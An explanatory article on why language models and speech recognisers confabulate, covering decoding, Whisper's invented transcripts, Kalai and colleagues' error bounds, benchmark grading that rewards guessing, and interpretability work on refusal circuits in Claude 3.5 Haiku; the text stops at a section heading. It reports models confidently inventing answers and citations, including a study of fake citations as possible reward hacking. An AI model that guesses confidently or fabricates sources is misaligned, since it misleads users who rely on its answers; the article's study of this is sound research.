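# Confabulation in text and speech models, and what users can be taught about it

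## What confabulation is and how text and speech models produce their words

In artificial intelligence, confabulation is fluent output that the input, the sources or the facts do not support. Most researchers call it hallucination. It occurs in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text. Both write by computing which words are likely, and both can keep writing when the evidence does not favour any particular words.

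In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on about 300,000 recordings of street sounds, animals, static and silence. The recordings contained no speech, so the correct transcript was empty, but Whisper often wrote "thank you for watching" or credited the subtitles to a volunteer community.

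### How a language model picks a word

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for".

The network first computes a raw score for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then applies a separate rule to choose a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes out about one time in three. Before the softmax step, the program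 can divide the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. The program appends the chosen word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so each chosen word affects the probabilities for the next.

This goes some way to explaining the three birthdays. The prompt calls for a date, many dates are plausible, and a random draw can land on a different one each time. "I don't know" is one more string competing for probability. (Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem about facts that follow no pattern.)

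Training does not add a test for truth. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of whatever word came next in a huge body of text. The only penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Later stages train the model on example answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers. These stages can make "I don't know" more likely, but they do so by changing the same weights.

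### The same procedure with audio attached

Whisper is an encoder-decoder, which means two networks in a row. It takes audio in windows of 30 seconds and measures the sound every 10 milliseconds, which makes 3,000 measurements per window; further layers halve the number. The encoder converts the result into vectors that describe the sound. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin call it "essentially a conditional language model", and the formula shows why:

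p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∏ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio and the y's are the tokens. Each new token depends on the audio and on the tokens already written. Clear speech determines the words, but noise barely constrains them, so the output then depends mostly on the language prior. This prior is the probability the model assigns to a string of words before it takes account of the particular audio. The decoder learns it from the training transcripts without being explicitly trained to do so.

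Whisper's developers noticed this effect early. In a passage that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, they describe how the model kept writing plausible names for the speakers, almost always wrong ones. Many training transcripts name the speaker, but the name can rarely be worked out from half a minute of audio. Whisper's invented "Thank you for watching" seems to be another example of the effect. Barański and colleagues trace it to training on video transcripts. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody curated the 680,000 hours of training audio by hand, so silence or music may have been paired with arbitrary text. OpenAI has not released that data, so this explanation is an inference from Whisper's outputs, but one of those outputs credits a subtitling community by name,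 which makes the inference hard to doubt.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), an older design, emits one symbol for every slice of audio, including a blank symbol that it can use for silence. It treats each symbol as independent of the others given the audio, so it learns no language prior. Jurafsky and Martin report that CTC recognisers are less accurate than encoder-decoders. An encoder-decoder's dependence on earlier words helps it transcribe mumbled speech, but also lets it keep producing words when there is no speech.

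### Where a check could sit

Neither procedure includes a step that checks the words against a source and removes what the source does not support. Whisper's closest equivalent uses the probability that a segment contains no speech and the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote, a measure of confidence. It suppresses the segment only if the no-speech probability is high and the confidence is low. Aparin and colleagues explain that confabulated transcripts often have high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so Whisper keeps them. Even a perfect confidence score would measure how probable the words are under the model, not whether anybody said them.

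De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, write that language models have "no built-in fact-checking", which is true of the model alone but not always of a chatbot. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the model from the product around it, which may search the web, call other programs and filter the result. The product can give the model real evidence and check an answer afterwards. But the model still writes its answer by next-word prediction, so a retrieved page makes a supported answer more likely without guaranteeing one.

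### Contradicted, unsupported, misheard

Suppose a memo puts a meeting on Tuesday. A summary that says Wednesday contradicts the memo, which researchers call intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says Tuesday in Room 4, when the memo names no room, adds something the memo does not support, which they call extrinsic hallucination. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) adopts this distinction from earlier work on text. Kalai and colleagues use the terms differently. They call an answer intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Their example of the intrinsic kind is the question of how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, to which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials (there is one).

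An unsupported statement can also be true, and the meeting may really be in Room 4. In the philosophy of memory, *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects to defining human confabulation as false memory, because a confabulated memory can be true by accident. A chatbot that guesses birthdays will sometimes be right, and a test that only compares its answers with the facts will count those correct guesses as knowledge.

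Speech adds a further distinction between a word the recogniser misheard and a phrase it invented. Frieske and Shi give examples of both. One recogniser turned "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" into "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch", which is wrong but sounds similar. Another output replaced "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now" with a passage that has no basis in the audio and begins "will you let annabel ask her if she sees".

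Frieske and Shi define invented errors as fluent text semantically unrelated to what the speaker said. For *HALAS*, a dataset of company earnings call transcripts, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) instead had annotators mark text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. The phonetic test seems better, since a mishearing can completely change the meaning ("this guy" for "the sky") and still come from the recording. It does require somebody to listen to the audio, which mattered in HALAS because annotators often found errors in the reference transcripts. Two annotators working independently agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

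Single words are harder to classify. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) grades substitutions on a three-point scale: "seek" for "Sikh" is identical in sound, "problem" for "prompt" is partly similar, and "several" for "disabled" has little or no similarity. A strict annotator could call the last one an invention, although it replaces one spoken word in an otherwise correct phrase.

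### The word itself

"Confabulation" is a clinical term. Korsakoff first applied it to patients with amnesia, according to the history in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from those that cover a gap in memory. Later writers called the second kind "provoked" because a question brings it on. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who has been married for 30 years. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, and when asked how he could already have four children, he falsely says they are adopted. Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* notes that such patients feel strongly that they are right.

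Chatbots behave in a similar way, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more exact metaphor than "hallucination" would help people understand these systems. *Confabulation* (2024) lists the usual reasons for changing the term. A hallucination is a false perception, and a chatbot perceives nothing. "Confabulation" may also carry less stigma for people with mental illness, and it implies no malice. The objection is that it is still a psychiatric word for a machine's error. Henry has beliefs and a damaged memory of an actual life, and de Boer and colleagues find a likeness to chatbots in behaviour but not in mechanism.

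They and Barański's group would also keep "hallucination" for speech recognisers, which take in a signal and report something that is not in it. That is a fair point about the metaphor, but there is still a reason to use one word for both systems, because in each a decoder fills the gap with probable text. Researchers have not agreed on a term. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a survey in which about 40% preferred a third word, "fabrication".

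The literature also contains two narrower meanings of "confabulation" that nearly oppose each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for wrong answers that are arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist however the question is rephrased and that the model never hedges. They would call the wrong sotorasib answer a "semantic illusion", because the model can get it right. A misconception that a model repeats under every wording would be a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. The broad sense, fluent and unsupported output, covers all these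 cases.

### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The match between stated or internal confidence and the share of answers that are right | Of 100 answers given at 70% confidence, 70 are right |
| Abstention | An output that declines to answer: "I don't know", or an empty transcript | A model declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right: 60% of all questions, 75% of those it answered |
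| Word error rate | Inserted, deleted and substituted words, divided by the words in the reference transcript | 3 insertions, 1 deletion and 6 substitutions against 13 words: 76.9% (Jurafsky and Martin) |
| Precision | The share of a detector's flags that are right | 30.1% for GPT-4o mini on Whisper transcripts in HALAS: about 3 flags in 10 |
| Recall | The share of all confabulations that the detector flags | 62.6% for the same detector: about 63 in every 100 |

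Good calibration does not mean good answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Word error rate has two weaknesses as a measure of confabulation. It needs a reference transcript with words in it, so it does not work on non-speech audio, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out. It also gives a mishearing and an invention the same weight. The HALAS annotators found inventions in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen.

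Another problem is that some studies count abstentions, such as "I don't know", as errors along with confident falsehoods. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had each been first author on a paper about hallucination. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish the two, and four said their own work had done so.

### Suspecting, checking, acting

All of these measures describe machines. The effect of a confabulation on a person also depends on three steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of user studies, defines them separately. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, though a user who tries this may not find the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. These steps don't always occur together,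 since people sometimes act on answers they doubt or reject answers they never checked.

An invented example shows why this matters for teaching users. Of 100 people who each receive a wrong answer, 40 suspect it, 20 of those check it, and 10 of those find the error and drop the answer. The other 90 rely on it. After a course, only 80 do. The course may have doubled the number who suspect the answer, which also doubled the numbers who check it and find the error. It may have left suspicion at 40 but led all 40 to check. It may have taught the same 20 checkers to search well enough that all of them find the error. Or ten more people may have started rejecting answers without checking, in which case they will probably reject good answers too. A study that measures only reliance would show the same fall from 90 to 80 in all four cases.

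Because of the last case, researchers distinguish reduced overreliance (acting on wrong output less often) from appropriate reliance (accepting right output as well as rejecting wrong output). To tell the other three cases apart, a study has to record whether people doubted the answer, whether they looked it up, and what they found, but few studies do. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and mark all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification, two as examining skepticism, and none as examining all three.

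## Mathematical arguments for why fluent predictors fill gaps

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part mathematical account of why a language model that lacks a fact often guesses, even though it could give "I don't know" most of the probability. Pretraining produces a model that guesses, and the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. Georgia Tech has announced a *Nature* article by the same four authors, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, whose title refers to the second part.

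### From judging statements to producing them

The proof compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Judging ought to be easier, since anyone who writes only valid statements has in effect already rejected the invalid ones. So a model that judges badly should also write badly, and the theorem quantifies how badly.

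Take all plausible strings of text and sort them into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid strings. (Real text contains mistakes, which should only make matters worse.) To set a question for the judge, toss a coin. On heads, draw a string from the training distribution, and the right verdict is "valid". On tails, pick any string from E at random, and the right verdict is "error". Any language model can serve as the judge: look up the probability it assigns to the string, and read the verdict as "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error strings. The bound is then

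err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a string the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid questions on which the model's verdict is wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For one person's birthday it is 1/364.
- δ compares the model with its training text. Take the strings above the threshold, the model's favourites. If they make up 70% of what the model writes but only 60% of the training text, δ is 0.1.

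The proof handles the two kinds of classification mistake separately. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, while the test draws the string with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the string adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model rejects valid strings that make up a share b of the training text, these mistakes add b/2 to err_iiv, because the test uses training text half the time. The model must then place roughly b of its own probability below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid strings below the threshold can hold very little of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

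A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the date was not in the model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is labeled an error, which is wrong for half the questions. That makes err_iiv one half and δ zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

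### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Without a small δ the bound is worthless. Return to the model whose favourites take up 70% of its output and 60% of the text. Multiply the probability of every favourite by a number s slightly below 1, then rescale so that everything again sums to 1. The training loss L(p̂ₛ), where p̂ₛ is the adjusted model, goes down. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this adjustment is exactly δ:

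δ = |dL(p̂ₛ)/ds| at s = 1

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction the network can move, so any network flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment should finish pretraining with δ near zero.

This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold and a model that gives every string the same probability satisfies it perfectly. It also seems to hold in practice. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, confidence matched accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies fully only to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. It doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a particular network design, since the proof uses only the fact that training fits the model to a distribution of text.

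### Facts that follow no pattern

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues model such "arbitrary facts" by assuming that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. If the training text never gives the answer, it might as well be drawn after training ends. The model is then no better than a coin toss at telling valid answers from invalid ones, so err_iiv is about one half on these questions and the bound gives an error rate of nearly 1. Over all questions, the error rate is at least roughly the share whose answers never appeared in training.

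Alan Turing found a way to estimate that share from a sample. The fraction of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. For example, if a sample of ten birthday mentions has five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two private people, then two of the ten occur only once. About one in five further mentions should therefore concern somebody not yet in the sample.

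This leads to the paper's best-known result, that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The once-seen facts serve as a gauge of how many facts the model never saw. They aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may well have memorised them.

The word "about" covers a good deal. The full statement, which holds with 99% probability, is

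err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the number of one-offs divided by N, the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Put sr at 20%, δ at zero and the wrong dates at 364. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With a million it is below 8%, and with ten thousand the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. In the other direction, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly sr, so for large N nobody could raise the bound by much.

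That model memorises every answer it has seen and, for other questions, guesses among the possible answers with equal probability. It also answers "I don't know", but only as often as that reply follows the same question in the training text. Its abstentions therefore reflect the writers' habits and are unrelated to what it has memorised.

A model can judge badly because of its design as well as missing data. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it, cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". It must give "her mind" the same probability after both, so it errs at least half the time across the two, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues place the failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in the same class of error. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them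 correctly.

### Why guessing survives later training

Vempala, who presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in a December 2025 talk, saw no reason in principle why post-training could not bring the rate of confabulation down to zero. The researchers see the way answers are graded as the obstacle.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability q of being right therefore scores q on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, so the best strategy is always to answer. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies out of 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors,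 so an honest refusal may still score lower than a confabulation.

Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then pays on average

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint prints 2, evidently a slip.)

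| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

School exams and research on confabulation have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two things. The first is an open rubric, which tells the model the threshold. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model scores best under some thresholds and a model that guesses more scores best under others, but a model that is told the threshold can adapt to it and score best under all of them. Researchers have since stated such penalties to frontier models in experiments. The second is to put the rubric into the benchmarks that everybody already reports, because a separate test for confabulation has little influence if all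 the famous ones keep rewarding guesses.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues use OpenAI's own figures to compare two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. Ordinary grading, which counts only right answers, puts o4-mini ahead by two points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the scores become −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 3, they become −201 and −56. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 under either penalty, higher than both models. However, nobody had told either model about a penalty, so comparing them under these rules is not entirely fair.

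That last figure points to a practical difficulty. A developer can train a model by sampling several answers to a question, scoring them and reinforcing the better ones. If the penalty makes the model answer "I don't know" every time, every sample scores 0 and there is no better answer to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) gives a theory of such collapses and notes that other groups had already run into an "abstention trap" when training models to abstain.

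The claim that grading causes confabulation is also harder to establish than the arithmetic. The arithmetic shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but it doesn't show that developers' training turns models into ideal test-takers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause besides benchmarks, the human raters whose preferences guide post-training and who often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

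Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the causal claim with preregistered predictions. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some taken straight after pretraining and others from later stages. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. These results fit the incentive explanation, but Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would concentrate where the incentive to fake was strongest, and it did not, even after three more models were added. The rise could instead come from models learning to follow instructions, and so supplying citations when a user asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict of "possibly, but not proven" seems right. Settling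 the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on invented citations.

### The same reasoning for speech

A speech recogniser has evidence about the right answer, namely the recording. Bayes' rule describes how that evidence ought to combine with the language prior:

P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

For two candidate phrases, this means multiplying the odds from the prior by the odds from the audio. Suppose a speaker says "take two", but people say "thank you" so much more often that the prior favours it by 100 to 1.

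| Recording | Audio favours "take two" by | Combined odds | Probability of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "take two" | 91% |
| Muffled | 2 to 1 | 50 to 1 for "thank you" | 98% |
| Noise that fits both equally | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 for "thank you" | 99% |

The muffled recording contains some evidence for the right phrase, but the audio would have to favour "take two" by more than 100 to 1 to overcome this prior. The winning phrase also has a higher probability in the muffled case than in the clear one, because the prior and the clear audio favour different phrases. A confidence score built on such probabilities would rate the wrong transcript above the right one, which may help explain why Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper assigned high confidence to many of its inventions.

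If the prior suits the recordings, the recogniser is rational to choose "thank you", and it will be right 98% of the time when the audio is this poor. The choice becomes less reliable when the prior comes from a different setting. On a film set, "take two" might be ten times as common as "thank you", and the odds given the same muffled audio would then be 20 to 1 in favour of "take two". The mismatch is more extreme for silence. If nearly every training transcript contained words, the prior assigns very little probability to an empty one.

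This argument idealises an end-to-end recogniser. Whisper is trained as a single system, without a separate prior and likelihood, and it isn't guaranteed to weigh the audio against the frequency of phrases as Bayes' rule requires, particularly on sounds unlike its training data. The example explains why errors tend towards common phrases, and more so as the audio gets worse, but its odds are invented and it can't predict an error rate.

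### Models that never err

Some models never produce an error, and any proof that models must err has to account for them. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, mention one that only outputs "I am a language model". Kalai and colleagues list several more: a model that always says "I don't know", one that repeats random passages from an error-free training text, and one that answers questions using a database and a calculator and declines everything else.

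These models do not contradict the bound, because each has a large δ. Take the model that repeats its training text, and suppose 20% of what the source would go on to produce is missing from that text. The model assigns its highest probabilities to the passages in the text. Those passages make up 100% of its output but only 80% of the source's, so δ is 0.2, which cancels the 20% error rate that the bound would otherwise guarantee. A model can avoid all errors on facts it could not have learned only by departing from the distribution it was trained on.

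Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent confabulation, though. A model that gives 7 March as everybody's birthday with complete certainty also has a large δ and is nearly always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what a model has to give up to avoid confabulating. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala with two main assumptions: true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, confabulate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that confabulates must also be innovating, because in this framework everything in the training data is true and every false statement must be new. More data doesn't help as long as the model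 continues to innovate.

The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about unseen statements. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays, where a claim about a new person has a one in 365 chance of being true, but not for arithmetic or anything else a model can work out. A sum that does not appear in the training text is still more likely to be true if it adds up. The theorem therefore applies to recalling facts with no pattern, which is a large part of what people ask chatbots for, but it is not an argument against new statements in general.

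Kalai and colleagues' framework also has gaps, some of which they acknowledge. It counts a response with one falsehood as an error, the same as a response with twenty, which is too crude for a long biography. It allows only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know"), although a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

### Breadth against validity

Another line of theory does not use probability. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine an opponent who picks a language from a known list, where a language is any infinite set of strings. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, the generator must produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language.

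Suppose the language is either all the whole numbers, or the multiples of ten together with every number up to some limit. The opponent has revealed 3, 20 and 47. If there is a limit, it must be at least 47, so the generator can safely produce any number up to 47 and any multiple of ten, but 48 might not be in the language. If the language is all the whole numbers, no finite number of examples can prove it, because a limit just above the largest example always remains possible.

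Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can always succeed for any list of this kind, although identifying the language is often impossible. Their method retreats to narrower and narrower sets that are sure to be valid, here perhaps just the multiples of ten. They asked whether a generator could stay valid and also cover the whole language, and Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it can't for most lists of languages and a wide class of models, including those based on next-token prediction. In the example, a generator that can produce every whole number will produce invalid ones if there turns out to be a limit. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows the same tension under every formal definition of breadth in the earlier work.

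The result is less severe if the generator only has to cover part of the language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that a generator can be valid and still cover a positive fraction of the language. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), that fraction can always be one half. No generator can guarantee more, because the opponent can compete with it for the remaining strings even when the generator knows the language. A generator that covers half the language overall can still leave large gaps, such as a topic it almost never touches. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage region by region, and for some lists no valid generator can keep that coverage above zero. When the strings are placed in a space of two or more dimensions, as they are inside modern models, the best generator for one possible language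 may have to be worse for another.

Examples marked as wrong help the generator. If it is told that 1,237 is not in the language, it can rule out every possibility except a limit below 1,237. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples a generator can achieve validity and full breadth for any countable list of languages. They suggest that post-training feedback, in which people mark answers as bad, may therefore be crucial.

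These theorems apply only loosely to chatbots. "From some point on" could mean after more text than anyone will ever write, and the generator cannot abstain. They do show precisely why "never say anything false" is a poor specification by itself, because a model can satisfy it by producing only a very narrow range of text.

### Is confabulation inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary of their paper that a model can avoid confabulating by abstaining when it is uncertain. They therefore reject some researchers' reading of results like these as proof that confabulation is inevitable. They add that abstaining doesn't require a large model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate which of its answers are reliable.

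Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the cause is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words and has no access to the world, so it cannot detect that a fact is missing and "cannot decline to respond without external mechanisms". Taken literally, this claim is hard to reconcile with a model that declined 52 of 100 SimpleQA questions.

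A stronger version of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is that "I don't know" is just another learned string, which a model produces without any grasp of when it applies. The SimpleQA figures are evidence against this too, though less decisive. If gpt-5-thinking-mini knew about as much as o4-mini and declined half the questions at random, it should have got about 12 in 100 right, but it got 22. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that an external checker, which compares each answer with a structured database and blocks those that fail, prevented all false answers in their tests. That is good evidence for using checkers where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that other methods can't work.

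A more serious difficulty comes from Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They grant the model perfect data and ideal training, and they let it treat everything it has not seen as false. All it has to do is remember which statements it saw. They limit only its memory. The memory required per fact, they prove, depends on how far apart the model keeps its confidence in facts and its confidence in non-facts (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of scores). For a model that accepts every true statement and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false ones, the cost when facts are rare is

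log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

A model needs 6.6 bits of memory per fact to accept only 1% of false statements as true, and 10 bits to accept only 0.1%. Each further halving of this error rate takes another bit, so eliminating the errors would take unlimited memory. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so at a 1% error rate, between three and four wrong dates per person would pass as true.

Under the loss function normally used for training, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact high confidence and each false statement either no confidence or exactly as much as a fact. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small transformers they trained on random strings and in larger models they fine-tuned on book numbers (ISBNs). It weakens the advice that a model should abstain when unsure, because the model is as confident in some false statements as it is in facts. With a stricter confidence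 threshold, the model can avoid these errors only by also refusing questions it could have answered.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses the theory of computation to reach a related conclusion. For certain families of yes-or-no questions, no program can answer every question correctly. A system can avoid all errors on them by abstaining, but the set of questions it is sure to answer correctly may have to be very small. Few users ask such questions, whereas limited memory affects every model.

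So calling confabulation "inevitable" is too strong if it means that no model could avoid it, but a model that does avoid it has to leave some questions unanswered. Guo and Li's result also indicates that a model could leave fewer unanswered if it can look facts up, because it is then no longer limited by how much it can store. Kalai and colleagues agree that search helps, but point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search doesn't settle the answer.

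## Laboratory tests of when text models guess and when they decline

The arguments about training and grading explain why developers might end up with a model that guesses, but not how a finished model comes to answer one question and decline the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of that process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which apologised and declined to answer. When they removed the chat formatting and had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball".

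### A default refusal and what turns it off

To find out what made the difference, the Anthropic researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal activity. This network uses 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name, such as sports or the city of Dallas. The researchers then traced which features increased or decreased the activity of others in the steps leading to the first word of the reply.

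One group of features, which Lindsey and colleagues call the "can't answer" features, makes the model more likely to reply "I apologize". The chat format alone seems to turn them on, so the model declines by default, and features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model replies "Basketball".

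The researchers had traced this path in an imitation of Haiku, so it was only a hypothesis about Haiku itself, and they tested it on the original model. They asked about Batkin again and raised the activity of the known-answer features. This suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named a sport, such as chess, apparently at random. When they lowered the activity of the known-answer features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

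The circuit can also fail when researchers don't intervene. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and Haiku declined when the researchers strongly suppressed them. Haiku seems to have recognised his name and responded as if it also had the answer. If other models work this way, the riskiest questions are about obscure details of well-known people and things.

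The evidence doesn't fully fit that account. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Activating the unfamiliar-name features should have made the model decline the Jordan question, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they found only part of the mechanism, and say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

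Some independent support comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Other researchers had already found similar features there, and by adjusting them could make the model refuse questions about known people or invent details about unknown ones. They had located the features in the version without chat training, but the adjustments worked on the chat version too, so chat training probably reuses a sense of familiarity that pretraining has already produced. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extends the test beyond English. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the steering worked on this wrong answer as well, which suggests that the mechanism responds to familiarity and not to truth. Pushing the Arabic features to more than three times their normal strength produced stray words of German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch. Repeats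 of the Haiku experiment on current frontier models seem to be lacking. (Other groups use internal activity of this kind to detect confabulations, which is a separate problem from explaining them.)

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

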